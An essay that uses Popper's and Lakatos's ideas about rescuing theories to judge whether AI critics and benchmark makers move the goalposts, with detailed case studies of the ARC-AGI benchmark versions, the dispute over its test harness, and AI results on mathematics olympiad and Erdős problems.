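Popper also criticised people who rescue a theory that was once testable. He argued that Marx's followers had made definite predictions about the coming revolution and, when these turned out to be false, reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper called such a rescue ad hoc, meaning that it serves only to protect the theory.

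Popper accepted some attempts to rescue a theory from a failed prediction, because scientists can rarely test a theory by itself. A prediction also depends on the instruments and the absence of human error, among other things, so any of these may be at fault when it fails. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his example of a legitimate rescue. In the early 19th century, astronomers noticed that Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. But they also worked out where that planet had to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune.

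If a critic claims that models can't reason and a model then passes a reasoning test, either the critic is wrong or the test is faulty. Blaming the test is legitimate if the critic draws a new prediction from the supposed fault. For example, people who suspected that models had memorised the GSM8K arithmetic problems could predict lower scores on new problems of the same kind, and for some models they were partly right.

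### Lakatos on judging a series of revisions

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that nobody could judge the rescue of a theory in isolation. In an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he imagined a physicist who finds a small planet off its predicted path and supposes that another planet is pulling on it. When a large enough telescope shows no such planet, the physicist suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it. When a satellite finds no cloud, he blames a magnetic field for disturbing the satellite's instruments. If any of these things had turned up, people would have celebrated a victory for Newton's theory.

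Each of these rescues was testable, so none was ad hoc by Popper's standard, yet something has clearly gone wrong by the end. Lakatos therefore assessed the whole series. A series of theories is progressive if each new version predicts something otherwise unexpected and some of those predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to correctly predict the return of a comet, whereas none of the imaginary physicist's bold predictions came true. Revisions that only reinterpret words and predict nothing new are even worse, and Lakatos called them "content-decreasing".

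Some skeptics have revised their claims about AI several times, and such a series of revisions can be justified or evasive. A critic who stops treating chess as a mark of insight may have a better theory of what insight is. The critic could have shown this, for example, by predicting in 1997 that a computer able to beat the world champion would still struggle for more than a decade to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. That prediction would have surprised many people and been correct. A critic who just drops each task from the list after AI succeeds at it is left with a claim that covers fewer tasks each time and explains nothing.

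Lakatos warned against judging theories quickly, because he thought that a young theory deserves some shelter from an established rival and that a degenerating one can recover. Thomas Young claimed in 1802 that his two-slit experiment had decided between two theories of light, but other scientists agreed only much later, after Augustin Fresnel had developed the wave theory further. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* cites an objection to this tolerance by the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who called the method "anarchism in disguise" because it never requires scientists to abandon a degenerating theory. The objection is fair, and it applies to AI as well. Lakatos's distinction can show that a skeptic's or an enthusiast's revisions are going badly, but it can't determine how many failures should make either of them give up.

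### Excluding counterexamples by redefinition

Lakatos had earlier studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. His dialogue *Proofs and Refutations* concerns a formula about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If *V* is the number of corners, *E* the number of edges and *F* the number of faces, then

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2.

A cube fits, because 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a student in the dialogue describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. Counting the inner surface as well as the outer one gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

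An easy way to defend Euler's polyhedron formula against the hollow cube is to say that a hollow cube isn't really a polyhedron. Lakatos called this "monster-barring". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, someone who keeps narrowing the claim may end up saying only that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds.

A better answer begins with the reason for believing the formula. The class had been discussing a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy, which starts by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This step fails for a hollow cube, whose surface is in two separate pieces, and for a picture frame, which has a hole through the middle. These counterexamples expose an assumption that the class had overlooked. Limiting the claim to solids that pass this step excludes the hollow cube, but for a reason that also applies to solids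 nobody has mentioned yet. Even this limit isn't quite right, because a cube with a square tunnel bored through it fails the step but still satisfies the formula (16 − 24 + 10 = 2), so the class has to keep looking for the general rule.

A critic whose test a machine has passed can do the same by asking why anyone thought the test required the ability. This is more useful than saying only that the pass doesn't count, which is monster-barring. The designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge questioned their own assumption when they admitted that working out what a pronoun refers to doesn't require common sense. Their correction applies to every test that rests on the same assumption, including any that machines still fail.

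### A critic with no new test

The essay *Summits and Goalposts* (2026) uses Lakatos's distinction to sort critics of AI. In climbing, a false summit is a point that looks like the top of the mountain until climbers reach it. The essay applies the term to abilities that seemed sufficient for intelligence, understanding or friendship until language models had them.

The friendship example comes from a graduate seminar. The teacher asked whether text-only relationships with an AI could be friendships, given that people already have such friendships with each other. A student who had made friends this way online replied that the question had revealed an assumption behind those friendships. If one friend travelled near the other, they would meet, and it would hurt to learn that a friend had visited a nearby town without getting in touch. Nobody can expect a chatbot to meet up. On this account,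 the student had held the same standard all along but noticed it only when comparing these friendships with AI.

That is plausible, and anyone can test the criterion on people. Two pen friends may be unable to meet because one is in prison or too ill to travel, and few of us would say they aren't friends. The criterion needs some revision. Perhaps it should require only that they would want to meet if they could.

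According to *Summits and Goalposts*, critics worth reading respond to a machine's success with a better theory, new tests and new predictions, while evasive critics invent reasons why the success doesn't count. Its example of good practice is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks. The series began with a published theory of intelligence, when the best systems still did very badly on the puzzles.

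But if the makers of a new test choose puzzles because current models fail them, they have predicted little when those models fail the test. Finding Neptune supported Newton's theory because astronomers had no other reason to expect a planet in that spot. The makers of a benchmark could earn similar credit by correctly forecasting what kind of system will eventually do well on it, or what else that system will be able to do.

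The rule is also unfair to critics who have found a real fault in a test but have no replacement for it. A teacher who discovers that a class saw the exam paper in advance knows that the marks are worthless, whether or not another paper is ready. This is compatible with Lakatos's claim that there is "no falsification before the emergence of a better theory", because he was discussing when to give up a theory, and the teacher is rejecting a piece of evidence. He may not have applied the principle strictly even to theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he seemed to think people could reasonably drop Marxism without a rival theory of capitalism.

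A revision can be correct even if it is ad hoc. Lakatos gives the example of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, which gave the wrong formula for the light from certain molecules. Bohr's followers replaced *m*<sup>2</sup> in the formula with *m*(*m* + 1) only because this matched the measurements. Wave mechanics, which replaced Bohr's theory, later explained why the change worked.

A critic who has no better test to offer can still be right that the old one was flawed. Discovering a shortcut in the test justifies saying "this pass doesn't show that the model can reason", but "the model can't reason" needs separate evidence, just as a leaked exam paper doesn't show that the pupils are ignorant. A critic who has rejected ten tests in a row, each for a good reason, and still can't describe a better one should also begin to question what ability they have in mind.

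### Criteria that were vague from the start

People who seem to be changing a criterion are sometimes just stating it accurately for the first time. Suppose a woman asks a friend whether any research shows that a dietary supplement works. He finds a trial. She asks for one that the manufacturer didn't pay for, and he finds one with public funding. She then objects that it had only 12 participants and no comparison group. He may well feel that she is inventing excuses, since he has twice found what she asked for. But she wanted to know whether to believe that the supplement works, and "any research" was a careless way to ask. A sensible person would also raise her objections about any other supplement.

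People often talk carelessly about AI. Someone who says that AI has never discovered anything may not be counting discoveries in which human scientists had most of the ideas, and would have said so if asked. An opponent who keeps offering examples will only get more objections. It is quicker to ask what the person would count as a discovery and why the last example fell short.

This excuse no longer holds if someone has asked the person what would satisfy them and they still can't say. Even if they are sincere, they haven't clarified anything. The excuse is also weaker for a published claim than for a casual remark, because the writer had time to choose the words.

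A related defence is that nobody had a satisfactory account of intelligence to begin with. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) reviews how psychologists have changed their accounts of human intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed one general factor and specific abilities for particular tasks. In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary abilities, and later psychologists added practical, musical and emotional intelligence. They made these changes to explain human intelligence, not in response to any machine's success.

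Pothos and Widdows also argue that intelligence testing favoured written answers to prepared questions, and that this preference strongly influenced how people have judged AI. If they are right, early tests rewarded what a program trained on text does best, which is a good reason to look for different tests.

On its own, this argument could excuse any new test, so it matters how Pothos and Widdows use it. They think that the greatest human achievements depend on language, invention, complex inference, self-awareness and having a body, and they conclude that chatbots currently fall short only on the last two. Requiring a body may seem suspiciously convenient, but Pothos and Widdows apply the same list to animals and conclude that human intelligence doesn't differ in kind from that of many other species. Someone who only wanted to protect human uniqueness would be unlikely to accept that conclusion.

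### What a shortcut does to earlier failures

When someone finds a flaw in a test, a small calculation can show how far to discount the result. The numbers here are invented. Before the test, an observer gives a system a 10% chance of having some ability. The observer also thinks that a system with the ability would pass 90% of the time, and one without it only 5% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to

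(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.67.

Then a researcher discovers a shortcut that lets systems pass 60% of the time even if they lack the ability. Replacing 0.05 with 0.60 in the formula gives 0.14. The observer was right to be impressed at first and is right to be much less impressed now, without having raised the standard of proof.

But the shortcut also makes a failure weaker evidence that a system lacks the ability. The strength of this evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a system with the ability fails divided by the chance that a system without it fails. A lower ratio means stronger evidence. The shortcut raises the ratio from 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, to 0.10/0.40, or 0.25.

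| | Before anyone knew of the shortcut | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass without the ability | 5% | 60% |
| Belief in the ability after a pass | 67% | 14% |
| Belief in the ability after a failure | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The difference grows when there are several failures. Three independent failures would divide the odds that the system has the ability by about 860 if there were no shortcut, but by only 64 with it. If a critic cited a string of failures as proof of a limit and now dismisses a pass because of the shortcut, they should also trust those failures less, since otherwise they are relying on the test only when machines fail it.

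The old failures can still count as much as before in two cases. In the first, the answers leaked onto the web after the older systems took the test, so those systems had no shortcut. In the second, the shortcut also saves systems that do have the ability from occasional slips. If it prevents the same share of failures in systems with and without the ability, those with it fail only about 4.2% of the time, and the ratio returns to 0.042/0.40, or 0.11. A critic who still cites the old failures should say which case applies.

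The 60% figure also needs evidence. Researchers can estimate such a figure from how well a system would do using only the shortcut. By that measure, the Winograd questions contained far too few shortcuts to explain the models' scores.

The same arithmetic applies to enthusiasts. Suppose that after a system fails a test, an enthusiast says the answer format is so awkward that systems with the ability fail 70% of the time. If systems without the ability still pass 5% of the time, the failure would lower the enthusiast's belief that the system has the ability only from 10% to about 8%. But a pass would then have raised that belief to just 40%, rather than the original 67%.

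### Six checks

When someone rejects a result that seemed to refute them, it helps to ask these questions. Each can mislead if used alone.

- Did they state the new criterion before the result? If so, they can't have invented it to escape. But a late objection may be correct, and a person who has stated dozens of criteria over the years can always point to one that no machine has met.
- Do they concede that the machine met the old criterion? Without this concession, they are moving the goalposts. It means little, though, if they go on citing the old failures at full weight. Someone who never accepted the old test has nothing to concede.
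- Do they have a reason for the change that doesn't depend on the result? Leaked answers should trouble even a person who hoped that the machine would pass. However, people look hardest for flaws in results they dislike, so a real flaw can still be part of a one-sided search.
- Does the new criterion lead to a prediction? Astronomers could look for Neptune. But a sound objection to a test may predict nothing further, while someone who builds a test out of models' known mistakes can easily predict that they will fail it.
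- Do they apply it to people and to earlier failures too? If many people who clearly have the ability would fail the new test, it is too strict. But equal treatment isn't always right. A person who passes a medical exam can usually do many related things that the exam leaves out, and nobody can assume this of a machine.
- Is there a result they would accept? This is Flew's question to the believer. Some people can honestly answer that there isn't one, because they think that no behaviour could prove understanding, but then they shouldn't present a machine's mistakes as decisive. Others name a feat so remote that they run no risk of having to accept it.

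The designers of the Winograd challenge do well on several of these checks. Hofstadter had raised the main objection eight years before language models succeeded, and the designers conceded that the models had largely overcome the challenge and that he had been right. Their reason for changing the criterion also applied to other tests. It is harder to say what result they would accept now, because two people marking the free-form tasks they recommended may disagree about whether a machine has passed. They should also give less weight to the poor scores in the 2016 contest as evidence about common sense. A critic would fail most of the checks by citing those scores as proof that machines lack common sense, ignoring the later successes and then announcing that pronouns had never mattered, but might still be right that the machines lacked common sense.

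## How a benchmark limit is revised: three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, began in 2019. AI systems have matched or beaten people on the first two versions, and on the third in one of its two test set-ups. After each success, the makers said that AI still fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and they released or announced a harder version. This invites the charge that they moved the goalposts. Anyone can check that charge by comparing what they said before and after each success, because they published definitions, scores and plans along the way.

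### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In his 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill. They can build knowledge of the task into a program, or give it enormous amounts of practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and details, his formula is roughly

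intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of *G* / (*P* + *E*).

Here *G* is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met, *P* is the relevant knowledge it had at the start, and *E* is what it has taken in from experience. If two programs reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent, provided its developers hadn't told it more about the game. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because the full definition measures them by the length of the shortest possible programs, which no general method can find.

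Chollet's practical substitute was a set of puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, followed by a new input for which the solver must produce the output. In a simple made-up example, the inputs contain green outlines, some closed and some with a gap, and in the outputs yellow fills the closed ones. The solver has to notice that the gaps matter, without being told the rule, and then get every cell of the new grid right. The puzzles call only for basic ideas that people acquire early, such as objects and simple geometry, and each has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one shouldn't help with the next.

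### The first two versions

ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved for five years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 913 teams entered the first contest, in 2020, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the foundation, a nonprofit, in 2024 to run the benchmark and its contests. On 5 December that year, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) called the benchmark "the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world" in *ARC Prize 2024*. The best contest entry had reached 55.5%, short of their 85% target.

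Fifteen days later OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing power, which cost thousands of dollars a puzzle. Both scores were higher than the 64% that online volunteers averaged on the harder of the two public sets in a study by Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University. Chollet announced o3's result and called it a breakthrough, but wrote that passing the test didn't amount to AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected it to score under 30% on a second version already in preparation.

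The o3 in that announcement was an unreleased preview that OpenAI had trained partly on ARC's public puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the o3 available to customers by May 2025 scored only 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting. The claim that o3 passed ARC-AGI-1 is therefore true only of the preview.

The foundation released the second version in March 2025. It kept the grids but required solvers to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stood for. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30 in the first version. The released o3 scored 3.0% in May, so Chollet's forecast was correct by a wide margin. The benchmark's makers advised treating scores below 5% as noise.

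The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people and kept those that at least two had solved. This supports the claim that every puzzle can be solved by some people, but not that a typical person can solve them all. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* put the average human score at around 50%. GPT-5.2 reached that average in December 2025, scoring 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle. The post also noted that the human testers had earned $5 a puzzle plus an attendance fee, and questioned whether some puzzles had more than one valid answer. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November.

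The makers had doubts about these scores. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they noticed that its reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the correct colour codes for ARC puzzles, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. They inferred that the training data included a lot of ARC material. They also suspected that developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and it can repeat this millions of times. After that much practice, nearly every hidden puzzle might resemble one it had already seen.

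The colour codes show that Gemini knew the format, but not that it knew the hidden answers. A much smaller model provides stronger evidence for the makers' suspicion. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 after training from scratch. Leading language models have thousands of times as many parameters. If a system that small can solve about a third of the puzzles, a good part of ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require general intelligence.

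### The third version

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The games are meant to test whether a system can explore, work out how an unfamiliar world behaves, choose a goal and plan how to reach it.

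A system's score depends on how many actions it needs. If people need *h* actions for a level and the system needs *a*, it earns

*S* = (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

for that level, up to a limit slightly above 100%. Taking twice as many actions as people therefore earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game of five levels, an agent that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%.

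ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the first results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures measure different things. The 100% means that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten players finished one public game, but only two of 14 finished another. Across all 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% under the scoring rule used for AI.

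The LessWrong user momom2 called the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the makers had chosen their measures to get a striking result. The complaint is partly right, because the human standard leaves out everyone who failed a level. But the gap was real, and readers would still have concluded that the models of March 2026 were very poor at these games if the makers had announced 48% against 0.26%.

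ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records a change to the scoring on 14 April, three weeks after the launch. The standard for each level changed from the second-best human player to the median of those who completed the level. ARC Prize also raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level wouldn't spoil an otherwise excellent game. It explained that a lucky early choice had sometimes set the old standard, and estimated that the changes added half a percentage point to both human and AI scores. It reissued 15 of the 25 public games at the same time. These revisions made the test slightly easier while every model still scored near zero, so they can't have been an attempt to keep AI from passing.

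### The harness dispute

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to send it a record of the game so far before every move. Someone has to decide what goes into that record.

The ARC Prize Foundation analysed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and traced their scores of less than 1% to faulty reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. On 29 July 2026, two OpenAI researchers offered a different explanation for the weak results of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. They wrote that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record when it passed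 175,000 characters.

OpenAI changed both settings by sending the private reasoning back to the model and replacing deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of the record. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that it used the same settings for every company to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

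When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways and published both results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It calls the original set-up the Standard harness and the other the Provider Adapter. The later scores in this table are Faisal's:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Old parts of the record | Deletes them | Has the model summarise them |
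| Private reasoning | Discards it | Returns it to the model |
| Notes | Invites the model to write some | Gives no such invitation |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% (cost $26,098) | 99.9% (cost $18,817) |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

People soon began quoting Astra's 99.9% alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was a Standard score on the hidden games. The technology site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made that comparison. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement on 7.8% in two months.

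The makers' statement in April supports the view that the Standard score is the model's own. They said the official leaderboard wouldn't use a harness because future AGI systems "will not need task-specific external handholding". They had evidence that such help could make scores misleading. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing three public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game but left it at 0% on another. Contest entries show the same problem on a larger scale, since their scores can reflect the developer's ingenuity as well as the model's ability. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard with a freely available model, a single graphics card and a great deal of engineering for this one benchmark.

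That argument doesn't work well against the Provider Adapter, which contains no advice about games. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex. The human testers also remembered their plans from one move to the next, so a harness that discards a model's plans puts the model at a disadvantage the testers didn't have.

The Standard harness is still useful because each company designs its own memory features, so a difference between two adapter scores may come from the features rather than the models. The Standard harness also tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize now says in its testing policy that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions", and it labels and reports their results separately.

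Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to find out which part of the adapter makes the difference, by running Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games and changing one component at a time:

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Delete old parts, invite notes (Standard) | 9.2 |
| Summarise old parts, invite notes | 63.1 |
| Summarise old parts, no invitation | 36.3 |
| Summarise old parts, return private reasoning, no invitation (Adapter) | 71.8 |

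Summaries alone closed 86% of the gap, and any company's model can write a summary. If that held generally, the foundation could remove most of the handicap while keeping a common harness. But Lencevicius counted only one run per game in each set-up, and two runs of the same game under the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. The games were also ones the adapter was known to help a lot with. TNW reports a GPT-6 Astra result that is consistent with the finding about summaries. Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", when it should have had little private reasoning to bring back.

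A simpler experiment by Lencevicius shows why deletion can be so damaging. A small OpenAI model had to recall a fact from earlier in an episode and choose the right one of ten options. With the full record, it succeeded all 200 times. When the harness had deleted the fact, the model still succeeded all 200 times if it could look the fact up again, but only 15 times if it couldn't, which is no better than guessing. Much of what a player learns in an ARC-AGI-3 game can't be looked up again, because the player worked it out and it appears nowhere on the screen.

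Neither number is the score of the model alone, since a model can't play until some program supplies it with a memory. Which number to cite depends on the claim. Someone who said that AI can't learn an unfamiliar game without instructions should accept the adapter result, because a general-purpose system did that. The Standard harness is a fairer way to compare Astra with Claude, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it with 81.2%.

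The dispute also weakens the earlier diagnosis, because part of what looked like bad reasoning in the first half of 2026 may have been lost memory. Lost memory can't explain all of it, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with both settings on.

### Whether the makers moved the goalposts

The makers can't have devised the later versions to escape a defeat, because work on each began before any model had passed the previous one. The second version was in preparation before o3 passed the first. The foundation let people try three games from the third version in July 2025, months before the winner of that year's ARC-AGI-2 contest scored just 24%. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with Knoop, work on a fourth version had begun by March 2026, when no model could score 1% on the third. But with a new version always under way, the makers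 were unlikely to run out of failures to cite.

The ARC Prize Foundation also conceded each success. It described the reasoning systems that beat the first version as "on par with the invention of LLMs" (ARC Prize, 2025), wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that modern models "excel at reasoning", and has published the 100% score for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Their statements about what a pass would mean are less consistent. In 2019 Chollet expected that a program with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations, including tasks that normally require human-like intelligence. He also warned that nobody had yet shown the test to be valid and that its puzzles might not be varied enough. In December 2024 he and his colleagues wrote that the benchmark was meant to measure "the essence of intelligence". By 2026 the foundation credited the systems that passed with "non-zero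 fluid intelligence", or some ability to deal with new problems. A reader of the 2024 statement would have expected a pass to mean more.

The foundation's account of ARC-AGI-2 is harder to defend. Its paper first cites the rising scores as confirmation that models had learned to reason, then attributes them to training on similar puzzles. Both may be partly true, but the scores are weaker evidence of reasoning the more they resulted from that training, and the paper does not estimate how much each contributed.

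For the third version, the makers said in advance that a system would beat the benchmark if it matched human efficiency on games it had not seen before. They didn't promise that such a system would be AGI, which they define as being able to learn any skill that people can learn, and just as efficiently. The series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, which they called "definitionally a moving target". After GPT-6 Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

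That is consistent, but the argument has changed. In the spring, ARC Prize wrote of its human data, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It then had positive evidence of something people could do and AI couldn't. Since September it can say only that evidence of AGI is missing, which is a weaker position until the fourth version shows a new gap between people and AI. The foundation also weakened its own position by putting "AGI" in the benchmark's name, which invites people to think that any system that passes is AGI.

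Knoop said in the March interview that the field can declare AGI once ARC runs out of gaps to test. A skeptic who names such a condition has met an important requirement, though this one leaves ARC's makers to judge how hard they have searched for gaps. And if a task counts as "easy for humans" when only two people in ten can solve it, a gap may remain long after AI has overtaken most of us.

Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and that it will test invention, with tasks that call for new ideas. Astra didn't prompt this theme, since the makers had already written in April that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach. Before any of this year's high scores, *Summits and Goalposts* argued that a fourth version wouldn't move the goalposts, because each version states in advance what success would look like. That is a fair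 description of the third version, but it will be true of the fourth only if the foundation publishes the scoring rule and the human results before the models take the test.

ARC-AGI's makers therefore didn't commit the fallacy of moving the goalposts, although they sometimes claimed too much for a test before AI passed it. People who cited their results may have committed it. Anyone who used a score of 0.26% to argue that AI can't adapt to anything new, and who now says that games never mattered, has dropped a criterion without admitting that a machine met it.

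### Dating a limit and linking old tests to new ones

Low scores on other hard benchmarks have become outdated just as quickly. Long Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, in January 2025, when the best model scored 8%. That score was low partly by design, because they had rejected questions that models of the time could answer. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found in October 2025 that the best agent scored 2.5%, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 a year later.

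Anthropic also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, despite its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Knoop had expected success at the games to signal that agents could work effectively in unfamiliar, open-ended fields. The lower score suggests that success at the games came before that ability, or is weaker evidence of it than Knoop hoped.

Anyone who states a limit based on a benchmark should therefore specify the harness and the set of questions, as well as the model and the date, as in "In March 2026 no leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games with the official harness". "AI can't learn new games" was a reasonable guess from the same data, but anyone who made it should have withdrawn it in September. They can still make a new claim, for instance about invention.

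One drawback of replacing a benchmark is that scores on the old and new tests aren't comparable. But keeping the old test doesn't help, because it stops separating the best systems. Ten entries in ARC Prize's list share a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, while their scores on ARC-AGI-2 range from 89.2% to 95.8%.

The research group Epoch AI deals with this in its capabilities index, which puts dozens of benchmarks on one scale. It uses a formula like the one Desai and colleagues borrowed from educational testing:

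score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one link the two tests. Epoch then fits *C*, *D* and *α* to all the scores at once. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

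A rough version takes only a few lines. Set *α* to 1. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 10.3% on ARC-AGI-2, which puts its capability 0.14 above the difficulty of the first and 2.16 below that of the second. The second version is therefore 2.30 units harder. With that number, a model's score on the old test predicts its score on the new one:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2, predicted | ARC-AGI-2, actual |
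|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5% | 41% | 42.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 45% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 80% | 92.5% |

The first prediction is very accurate and the others are too low. One linking model isn't enough, so Epoch uses many. The formula also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, so its predictions will be wrong for a model trained heavily on one kind of puzzle.

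In March 2026, even a well-fitted scale couldn't have shown how far models were from solving ARC-AGI-3. Every model scored close to zero, which would happen whether the test was somewhat too hard or far too hard. A general-purpose model closed the gap within six months, though many people had taken the 0.26% score to mean that models were a long way from solving the test.

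## Mathematics in 2025 and 2026: a limit that gave way

ARC Prize wrote its games to test AI, and people could dispute the scoring rule and the harness. Mathematics leaves less room for such disputes, because its famous problems are older than language models and mathematicians nearly always come to agree on whether a proof is correct. People have long claimed that machines can't discover mathematics. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never built, had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". That was a fair description of Babbage's machine. Critics have since said similar things about language models, and in 2025 and 2026 several of these claims lasted only months.

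### Olympiad problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. After the July 2025 contest, a testing project called MathArena gave the problems to the leading publicly available AI models. Its verdict, which Gadgil (2025) quotes in *AI for Mathematics*, was "Not Even Bronze". The best model earned about 13 of the 42 points, and a bronze medal required 19.

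Within days, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the time the students had. Olympiad officials marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. As Vatter recounts in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, both models solved five problems and failed to solve the hardest, tying them with 46 students for 27th place.

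MathArena's conclusion remained true of the models it had tested, but anyone who had taken it as a limit on language models in general was proved wrong within the week. The gold medals were limited evidence too, because olympiad problems have solutions that fit on a few pages and that the setters already know, and Vatter found that the same models often made mistakes in basic logic. A critic who replied that research is different wasn't moving the goalposts, unless they had earlier offered the olympiad as the test.

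### The Erdős announcement

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Listing a problem as open on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already solved the ten problems. Weil deleted the post.

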